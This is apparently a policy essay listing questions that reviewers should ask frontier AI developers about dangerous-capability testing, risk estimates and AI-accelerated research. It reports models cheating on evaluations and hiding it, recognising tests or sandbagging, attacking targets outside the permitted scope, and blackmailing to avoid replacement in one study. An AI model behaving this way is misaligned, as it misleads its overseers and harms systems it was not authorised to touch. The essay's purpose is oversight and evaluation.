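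This effort is called elicitation. It can include better instructions, software tools, many attempts, extra training, and more computation while the model works. People who use a model for harm may put in a lot of effort, so a casual test will understate what they can get the model to do.

The test set-up can have a large effect on a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an AI agent must work out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* emphasises that the model was the same in both runs. Being good at games isn't dangerous, but a hacking test could be just as sensitive to the set-up.

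Computation is the easiest part to measure. Testers count it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on a simulated company network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model's results were still improving at that limit, so they are a minimum estimate of what it can do. If they had levelled off well before the limit, that would have been some evidence that more computation alone wouldn't help.

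A good answer includes that curve, lists the tools, instructions and any special training used, and explains why the effort matches what a determined attacker would make. An answer like "we followed industry best practice for elicitation" is evasive. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, which could help attackers or competitors, but they can show them to the reviewer in confidence.

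> 4. Whom or what did you compare the model with, and under the same conditions?

A score of 60 percent on a virology test means little to a reviewer who doesn't know whether a virologist would score 20 or 90. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not whether the model's abilities were worrying. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the same chart and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

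Their chart also shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while the model had to pick only one, which is much easier. Reed and colleagues disclose this difference, but a developer could leave it out and claim that its model beat the experts.

Comparisons with an earlier model can also mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on the easier form of this test, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder form, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier form had probably reached its ceiling, so a reviewer relying on that result would have missed a real increase in ability. OpenAI can't be blamed for not following SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published it only after OpenAI's report came out.

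In a good answer, the developer explains who the human participants were, how it recruited them, how much time and help they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer that reports a result "above human average" without specifying which humans is being evasive, since a model could beat the average member of the public at virology without being very good at it.

### What counts as success

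> 5. What counted as a success, and when did you decide that?

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol provides the best case for asking this. METR gives models coding tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled human. It then estimates the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human two hours.

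GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task rules out, to get a better score. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, so its estimate depended on how it counted those attempts, as METR (2026) explains in its summary of the test:

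| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* gives two estimates of the model's ability on the same tasks: roughly as good as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, or able to do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. A developer could, without inventing anything, report the lower estimate to make the model look harmless or the higher one to impress investors.

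Whether to count cheating as failure depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job should count it as failure, because an employer wouldn't accept the result. But if the worry is hacking, that scoring is misleading, since a model that breaks into the grading system has shown some skill at breaking into systems.

Fixing the rule in advance stops a developer from choosing the most convenient number afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee a good measurement. METR had a rule, which gave 11.3 hours, and still considered none of the numbers robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts, for instance, removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR instead used other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and the general trend in AI progress, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was sensible, but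 it is much weaker evidence than a clean test would have been.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests, and gives a rate of 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for the older GPT-5.4.

A good answer includes the scoring rule, dated before the test, the number of disputed attempts, and the results under other plausible rules. A single figure with the note "we excluded invalid runs" is an evasive answer, because the reviewer can't tell how many runs the developer excluded or whether they were mostly successes.

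### How much the numbers show

> 6. How many attempts did you make, how many succeeded, and what true success rates are consistent with that?

Suppose a developer reports that its model never completed a certain attack. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would make the observed run of failures less than 5 percent likely. The largest rate that survives is

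*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For ten attempts without a success, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the true rate could be as high as about 26 percent (the one-sided 95 percent upper bound). To bring that bound below 1 percent, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1. The reviewer of Heron asked for 300 attempts because this requires at least 299 without a success.

| Attempts, all failures | True success rate could be as high as |
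|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even a 1 percent success rate can be worrying if an attacker needs only one success and can easily try again. At that rate, a model has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test models such as Mythos Preview. An attack on the network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows that the model can do it but gives only a rough idea of how often it would, because with so few attempts a standard 95 percent interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

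Differences between models are even less certain. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts on the same network, while AISI later reported 3 in 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, twice the first version's rate, but if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

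The average number of steps completed is more informative to a reviewer than the number of complete successes. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Measuring partial progress can show that a model is getting closer to a dangerous ability before it has any complete successes.

The model never succeeded at Cooling Tower, the industrial test in question 2. AISI did not say how many attempts the model made. If it made ten, as on the other network, its true success rate could still have been 26 percent. AISI also warned against reading the failure as weakness at industrial attacks, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network and never really reached the industrial part.

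These rates describe performance on the test network, which may be easier or harder to attack than a real one. The Last Ones had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

AISI's next test, Zero Energy, was meant to be harder. It simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attack. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. By the same arithmetic in reverse, 12 successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78 percent. But a set-up error gave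 the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had no human or AI security team to respond to an attack, that one of Windows' protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the systems lacked the latest security updates. With these caveats, the result is strong evidence that both Astra models can successfully attack this network, and a reason to worry about other networks.

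Cost is rarely a good excuse for a small sample. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 300 runs at that price would cost about $50,000. A university lab may not be able to afford that, but it is a trivial amount for a company about to launch a frontier model. Each run took around 15 hours, but a developer can do many at once.

A good answer therefore gives the number of attempts and successes, the uncertainty interval and some measure of partial progress. An evasive developer writes only that the model "was unable to complete the attack". A very wide interval is fine if the developer admits it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and that METR researcher David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

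> 7. What result would have led you to conclude that the model had crossed your threshold?

Many developers have safety frameworks with thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. If no test result would have convinced the developer that its model had crossed a threshold, the tests had no influence on its decision about safeguards.

OpenAI gave a fairly good example in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. Business Standard describes that level as the ability to find unknown flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely without help. OpenAI treated the uncertainty as a warning instead of waiting for proof, which is sensible when missing a dangerous capability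 would do much more damage than a false alarm.

The tests must also be able to detect when a model crosses a threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. But a model may do well on such a test because the answers were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI was concerned about this, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two flaws that nobody had reported. If its score had fallen sharply on the second version, the reviewer would have known to distrust the first score.

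The best answers describe a combination of results that would have meant the model had crossed the threshold, and give a date showing that the developer set this out before the test. Reed and colleagues note that Anthropic already publishes a threshold for each benchmark, but they would also like to know how it combines the separate results into a verdict. They don't ask for rigid rules, and they accept that developers may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole because the science is young. The statement "Taking all the evidence together, we judged that the model remains below the threshold" would fit that approach, but on its own it is evasive because a developer could say it after almost any set of results.

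### What the model does when nobody asks

> 8. What signs did you see that the model recognised the test or held back, and how did you look for them?

AI models can behave better when they suspect they are being tested, so a test can underestimate how often they misbehave. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and that they took fewer covert actions when they did.

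Newer evidence is similar. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed test environment to see how much it could find out. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. An agent that can do this can presumably also tell that it is being tested.

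A model that recognizes it is being tested might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Because recognition can shift results in either direction, a reviewer can't correct for it by simply adding a safety margin to the score.

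Asking a model about its own behaviour is not much help. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently admit to cheating when testers asked them about it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

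A developer with a good answer can say how it searched the transcripts for signs that the model recognized it was being tested, how many transcripts contained them, and whether results differed between those transcripts and the rest. It might also have tried extra training to recover any hidden ability. Reviewers can't judge a claim of "no evidence of sandbagging" without a description of the search.

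> 9. What did the model do that nobody asked it to do?

Capability tests usually record whether the model reached the goal. The most alarming events may happen while the model is working toward it, and a table of scores will not include them.

In September 2026 AISI reported on simulated security exercises in which models sometimes attacked software outside the permitted targets. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the attacks still occurred occasionally after AISI clarified the limits in the instructions. Astra often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as permission. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block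 such activity, and it named the model's possible awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of the results.

OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0 percent of cases, against 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. Both findings could be correct. OpenAI designed its test around the Hugging Face break-in and looked at what models do when a task is very hard or impossible. After an embarrassing incident, a developer will probably work hard to prevent another like it, and may well succeed without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. A reviewer who saw only one of these results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model to worry about.

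Some researchers doubt that artificial scenarios reveal much about a model's real tendencies. The best-known dispute concerns an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the researcher Lynch, who acknowledged that the study's designers kept removing options until the harmful one was the best left, but pointed out that the model could still have accepted being replaced. I think the critics have a point about rates, because a figure of 29.2 percent in one simulation doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use. But a model that behaves harmfully in a contrived test is capable of choosing that behaviour, and the reviewer can then ask how different the real setting is.

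A good answer lists every kind of unrequested action, how often it occurred, what the instructions were, and whether it also occurred in the developer's own everyday use of the model. OpenAI shared some incidents from its own everyday use with METR. An evasive answer is that the model followed instructions in the overwhelming majority of cases. AISI used nearly those words about its own tests in July, but it also reported that 10 of 122 runs went wrong.

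### How long the answers last

> 10. Until when, and through which changes, do these answers hold?

Forecasts of what models can do in cybersecurity have been too low. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI also spent five months building a test called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models released that year solved it. If specialist testers can be that wrong about the coming months, a developer's confident prediction for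 the next year deserves little weight.

A developer's answers can become outdated even when the model doesn't change, because users can get more out of it as they find better instructions and build better tools. Comparisons with other tools can also become outdated as those tools improve. Heron's developer claimed that criminals already have tools nearly as good. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The developer's claim could therefore be false at launch and true half a year later, when the reviewer would have less reason to restrict Heron.

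Measurement is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, their November update for METR. A model that solves nearly every task in a test may be slightly or vastly better than the test can show.

METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, is a useful template for an answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. It based this judgment partly on the absence of risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives, or the tools and access it had. A reviewer can ask for new testing whenever one of these changes. The developer of Heron, for example, might say that its answers hold for four months, or until it adds new tools, trains the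 model further or raises the computation limit for customers. An answer such as "We continuously monitor the evolving landscape" would not commit the developer to any new testing.

### The objection that this rewards developers who look less hard

A developer that makes ten attempts and finds nothing can report a clean result, while one that makes 300 and succeeds twice has to report both successes. If reviewers and newspapers punish bad findings, they penalize the second developer for testing more, and it may test less next time. This is a real danger. When OpenAI let METR examine GPT-5.6 Sol, one result was a headline about how much the model cheats.

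If one developer reports zero successes in 10 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent, whereas a second developer's 2 in 300 puts the upper bound at about 2 percent. A reviewer who compares these bounds rather than the number of bad findings will correctly conclude that the second developer has made the stronger case for safety. Reviewers should likewise treat abilities that a developer didn't test as unknown and, if the possible harm is severe, assume that the model has them until someone shows otherwise. Developers that test less will then find it harder to get a favourable review.

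Arithmetic is less helpful for judging what a model tends to do, because nobody can list everything it might do. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had found open misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, because a company that catches cheating would probably catch something worse. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to hide it.

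The reviewer should judge the developer's monitoring separately from the model's behaviour. Finding misbehaviour is evidence that the monitoring works, but it also counts against the model. Finding none is evidence that the model is well behaved only to the extent that the monitoring has caught such misbehaviour before. The developer can show this by planting known examples and reporting how many its staff detect.

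McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. Both companies had looked for problems and hid what they knew, so better questions alone would not have stopped them. A reviewer also needs some independent retesting. Publishing how thoroughly each developer searched for problems, along with what it found, would at least help keep readers from assuming that a model with a short list of problems is safe.

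## Questions about how harm could occur and how much risk is acceptable

A capability test score shows what a model can do for skilled testers, but it doesn't estimate risk. In the safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues follow, risk combines the probability of harm to people with its severity, and a test score measures neither. Harm also depends on who gets the model, whether they can carry out the rest of the plan, and what obstacles they face.

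In biology, a model can do well on written tests and still give beginners little help in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025, a few months after Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to beat experts on some written tests. They split 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one with access to leading AI models of that generation and the internet, and the other with only the internet. Both groups attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the workflow, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the other group.

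This null result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. With so few completions, the models could have changed the success rate by anything from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7, which means they could have nearly doubled beginners' success. The group with AI also did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimate from pooled data that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial does show that a high score on a written test doesn't necessarily carry over to the laboratory. It can't establish how the stronger models of 2026 would affect beginners' performance, or how any model would affect that of trained biologists.

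The nine questions below connect a capability to a harm, and they continue the numbering of the ten about capabilities.

### Who could do it, and what the model adds

> 11. Who could cause this harm, and by what steps?

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to a particular harm and through whom. Suppose that Heron knows a lot of biology, and its developer worries about small groups who want to release a pathogen. In this invented case, half of the groups get the materials, 20 percent of those make the pathogen with Heron's help, 10 percent of those avoid discovery, and half of those release it effectively. The chance that a group completes all four steps is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent. Without Heron, only 8 percent of the groups with materials would make the pathogen, and the chance of success would fall to 0.2 percent.

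Once the developer has written out the steps, a reviewer can see that Heron matters at only one of them. A version that scored better on laboratory questions could raise the 20 percent, but it wouldn't help the group avoid discovery. If a later version could also help a group hide its purchases, the 10 percent would rise too, and the two effects would multiply. A claim like "Malicious actors could misuse the model" doesn't specify an actor or a step, so the reviewer can't tell which test results are relevant to it.

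> 12. What does the model add to what these people could already use?

Researchers call this addition the marginal risk. For Heron, it is the difference between 0.5 and 0.2 percent. The comparison is fair to developers because withholding a model does little good if an equally helpful one is free to download.

Measuring only the risk a model adds to what is already available also has a serious flaw, because the baseline rises with each release. Suppose three companies release models in turn, raising an attacker's chance of success from 0.2 percent to 0.5, then 0.8, then 1.1. Each company can truthfully report that it added only 0.3 points, yet together they have made attackers more than five times as likely to succeed. In February 2026 Anthropic built this comparison into its policy. It would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released one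 as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that under the same policy Anthropic aims to report candidly on a model's absolute risk even where the marginal risk is small. A reviewer should ask every developer for both the marginal risk, measured against today's tools, and the absolute risk, measured against a fixed date before such tools existed.

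### A worked estimate

> 13. How likely is the harm, how severe would it be, and where did each figure come from?

For one kind of harm, a developer can combine the answers like this:

The yearly risk a model adds can be estimated by multiplying the number of attempts to cause harm per year by how much the model raises each attempt's chance of success, the share of attempts that get past safeguards, and the loss from each successful attempt.

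All the figures in this table are invented.

| Input | Value | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 50 | How many groups would try only because Heron exists? |
| Success chance with Heron | 0.5% | Who estimated each step, and from what evidence? |
| Success chance without Heron | 0.2% | Compared with which tools, on what date? |
| Share that gets past safeguards | 20% | How skilled were the people who tried? |
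| Loss from one success | $10 billion | Does this include deaths, and how bad is the worst case? |

The result is 50 × 0.003 × 0.2 × $10 billion, or $0.3 billion a year. This is an average based on a 3 percent chance each year of an extra $10 billion disaster, so in most years Heron would appear to have cost nothing.

The same figures give a baseline of $1 billion a year from groups working without Heron. Without safeguards, Heron would add $1.5 billion a year. The estimate assumes that the safeguards would stop four attempts in five, which leaves a residual risk of $0.3 billion a year. That assumption needs its own evidence.

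If Heron raised the chance of success to 5 percent instead of 0.5, the added risk would grow sixteenfold, to $4.8 billion, because the 0.2 percent baseline stays the same. The reviewer should therefore ask what evidence rules out 5 percent. By the arithmetic for runs of failures, 59 independent failures in a row would rule it out. Confirming that the rate is below 0.5 percent would take 598, and the trial described above had only 153 participants across both groups. A developer is unlikely to have measured the 0.5 percent directly, so the figure has to come from judgements about the separate steps, some of which are easier to test. If 20 percent of 77 beginners completed the second step with Heron's help, the true rate would probably lie between 13 and 30 percent, which is precise enough to be useful.

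The formula also assumes that the same 50 groups would try with or without Heron. A group that tries only because Heron exists would otherwise have had no chance of success to subtract, so it adds more risk than the formula allows for.

### Numbers, words and false precision

If a developer gives numbers, a reviewer can see its assumptions, change one to check whether the conclusion still holds, and compare the forecast with events a year later. Verbal estimates are much harder to test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice (a model broadly pursuing harmful aims of its own) is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from it. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1 percent and 80 percent, which leaves a 0.2 percent chance of uncontained misalignment. Another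 might read them as 10 and 55 percent, which leaves 4.5 percent. Both readings are reasonable, but the second implies a risk more than twenty times as high.

The case against using numbers is that the inputs may be little better than guesses. Suppose honest experts give a range for each of Heron's inputs: 10 to 200 attempts, an added success chance of 0.1 to 1 percentage point, 5 to 50 percent getting past safeguards, and a loss of $1 billion to $50 billion. The estimate then ranges from $500,000 to $50 billion a year. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but the range is still enormous. A developer could also manipulate the estimate by halving each of the four original inputs, which would cut it from $300 million to about $19 million, and nobody could prove any single choice wrong. Anthropic has acknowledged that its policy did not produce agreement on how much risk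 particular models pose, especially in biology, thezvi reports in another post on the policy.

There is a good case against using a single risk estimate as a pass mark, but reviewers still have reason to ask for estimates, because a developer that releases a model has already judged the risk small enough, whether or not it wrote down a figure. A reviewer can ask for a range and the source of each input, then concentrate on the input that most affects the result. If nobody has any basis for an input, the developer should say so instead of giving a number.

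> 14. What evidence would show that your estimate is wrong?

Heron's developer might answer that it would revise the estimate if more than 30 percent of beginners completed the second step, if a skilled group got past the safeguards in under a week, or if police found a plot that had relied on an AI model. Somebody could observe each of these events. An answer such as "We would revise our view in light of new evidence" commits the developer to nothing, because it doesn't say what evidence would count.

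### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

> 15. What level of risk did you decide in advance to accept, and who decided?

Risk managers normally set their criteria before they analyse a risk, so that the result can't influence the standard. In older industries a public authority often sets the upper limit on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as about the most that members of the public should have to tolerate from a hazardous activity nearby. No authority has published a comparable figure for frontier AI.

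The EU's Code of Practice lets developers that sign it make the first judgment about how much risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, the developer must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, though they may also draw on the model's tendencies or on risk estimates. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The developer must justify why it considers the risk in a given tier acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. It then compares each model with the tiers and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess the risk again.

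For Heron, the lowest tier might be "can explain published methods", the next "helps beginners complete the second step at least twice as often", and the highest "lets beginners complete every step". The developer could release a middle-tier model to customers whose identity it has checked. A reviewer could then dispute the "twice" threshold or the identity checks without arguing about safety in general.

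ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the consultations on the code, objects to this arrangement in *GPAI Code of Practice*. It argues that every systemic risk is unacceptable, and that companies with a commercial interest should not set the risk tiers or judge what is acceptable. The first claim goes too far, because taken literally it would block a model that adds a tiny risk of one attack while helping hospitals prevent many others. The second is much harder to answer. The AI Office can challenge a developer's justification, but the developer has chosen the starting point, and the office must show that a tier is too generous. ALLAI also wants developers to state what public benefit justifies the risk. That would be a sensible addition, since nobody can apply the balance test without knowing the benefits as well as the risks.

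ALLAI observes that the code largely formalises what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing in their own frameworks. Those frameworks mostly define their thresholds in words. For example, Anthropic's system card of September 2026 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, and attackers with more resources, such as teams with their own experts.

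The distinction is useful because the two thresholds correspond to different inputs in the estimate. CB-1 is mainly about the number of people who could make a serious attempt, and CB-2 about the size of the loss. A trial with beginners, like the one from 2025, is therefore relevant to CB-1 but hardly at all to CB-2. If only two expert teams a year attempted an attack with Heron's help, but a successful attack would cost $1 trillion, the added risk would be $1.2 billion a year, assuming the same chances of success and the same safeguards. That is four times the figure for the 50 less capable groups.

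The word "significantly" makes a threshold ambiguous, because two honest reviewers could look at the same trial and disagree about whether a 1.4-fold improvement is significant. The wording of a threshold can also change, as when Anthropic updated its threshold for novel weapons in the August risk report. A reviewer should ask the developer which version applied to the model, and ask for one example of a result just above the threshold and one just below it.

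Anthropic's policy gives the chief executive, the board and others in the company's governance a chance to veto big advances in capability, according to thezvi. In answering question 15, a developer should name the people who could have blocked the launch and say whether any of them had no financial stake in it.

> 16. Did the decision hold when the model arrived?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to delay development that might be dangerous, when competition made it hard to keep. thezvi argues that people had relied on the promise in important decisions, but credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy inside the company, thinks the mistake was making such specific commitments.

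Sometimes a developer is right to move a threshold, for example because a test turned out to measure the wrong thing. The reviewer needs the dated versions of the policy, the reason for each change, and the results the developer had seen when it made the change. A change made two weeks after a model crossed the old threshold deserves more suspicion than one made a year before.

### Risk before release

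A review at release can come too late, because a developer may use a model inside the company for months before any customer does. ALLAI lists among the dangers of internal use leaks, misuse by insiders, and development environments built on flawed assumptions. Anthropic argues in its August report that its own use of its models is more likely than customers' use to lead to catastrophic harm from misalignment.

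> 17. Which unreleased models are you using, since when, for what work, and what can they access?

The answer can change quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that they accounted for much of the company's productivity gains. A good answer covers each unreleased model, including any the developer never intends to sell.

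> 18. How much faster is your research because of AI, and how do you know?

If AI does more of the work of building AI, the next model arrives sooner and can do even more of that work. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this matters for safety because each round leaves less time to check a model before it starts helping build the next one.

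The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Since October 2025, the models' benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI.

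These figures are fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble most research. On the other hand, thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models, and not its unreleased ones, could easily have concluded that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

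Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for such data. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but the models improved only about twice as fast. Both could be true if other parts of the research slow the overall pace, but a developer that reported only the survey would give a very misleading answer. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small survey in its February risk report, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

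Anthropic's threshold shows how hard it is to act on such measurements. The threshold is two years of ordinary progress in one year, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up. In August, the company told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of two. The private version of the same report called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one set of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

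When the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, the difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 has no practical meaning. A developer with such an imprecise measure should leave a safety margin by starting its precautions well before the threshold, for example at 1.5.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that counting expectations helps because the research behind an acceleration is over by the time benchmarks reveal it. A week earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it noticed one such acceleration only afterwards. The disadvantage of counting expectations is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and forecasts for future models were among the material Anthropic kept out of METR's public report.

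Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but a poor one for keeping them from a government reviewer who is bound to secrecy.

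OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. But employees may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, as iXBT notes in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold, while OpenAI's version of a general capability index rose by 16.4 points a year, compared with 14 in an outside estimate for a longer period. Reviewers should ask for measures of both agent activity and research progress, because more activity does not necessarily mean faster progress. OpenAI wants developers to track and publish such indicators.

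In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to tell the American government how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The proposal does well on necessity, since the largest developers already collect much of this information and a short report would burden them less than a new round of tests. Its suitability depends on how the government uses the answers. One reasonable use would be to start reviews earlier, or repeat them more often, when a developer's research speeds up.

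> 19. What will you do when your research reaches the threshold, and how could an outsider tell that you did it?

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research would be exempt. Amodei would like Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and safety research.

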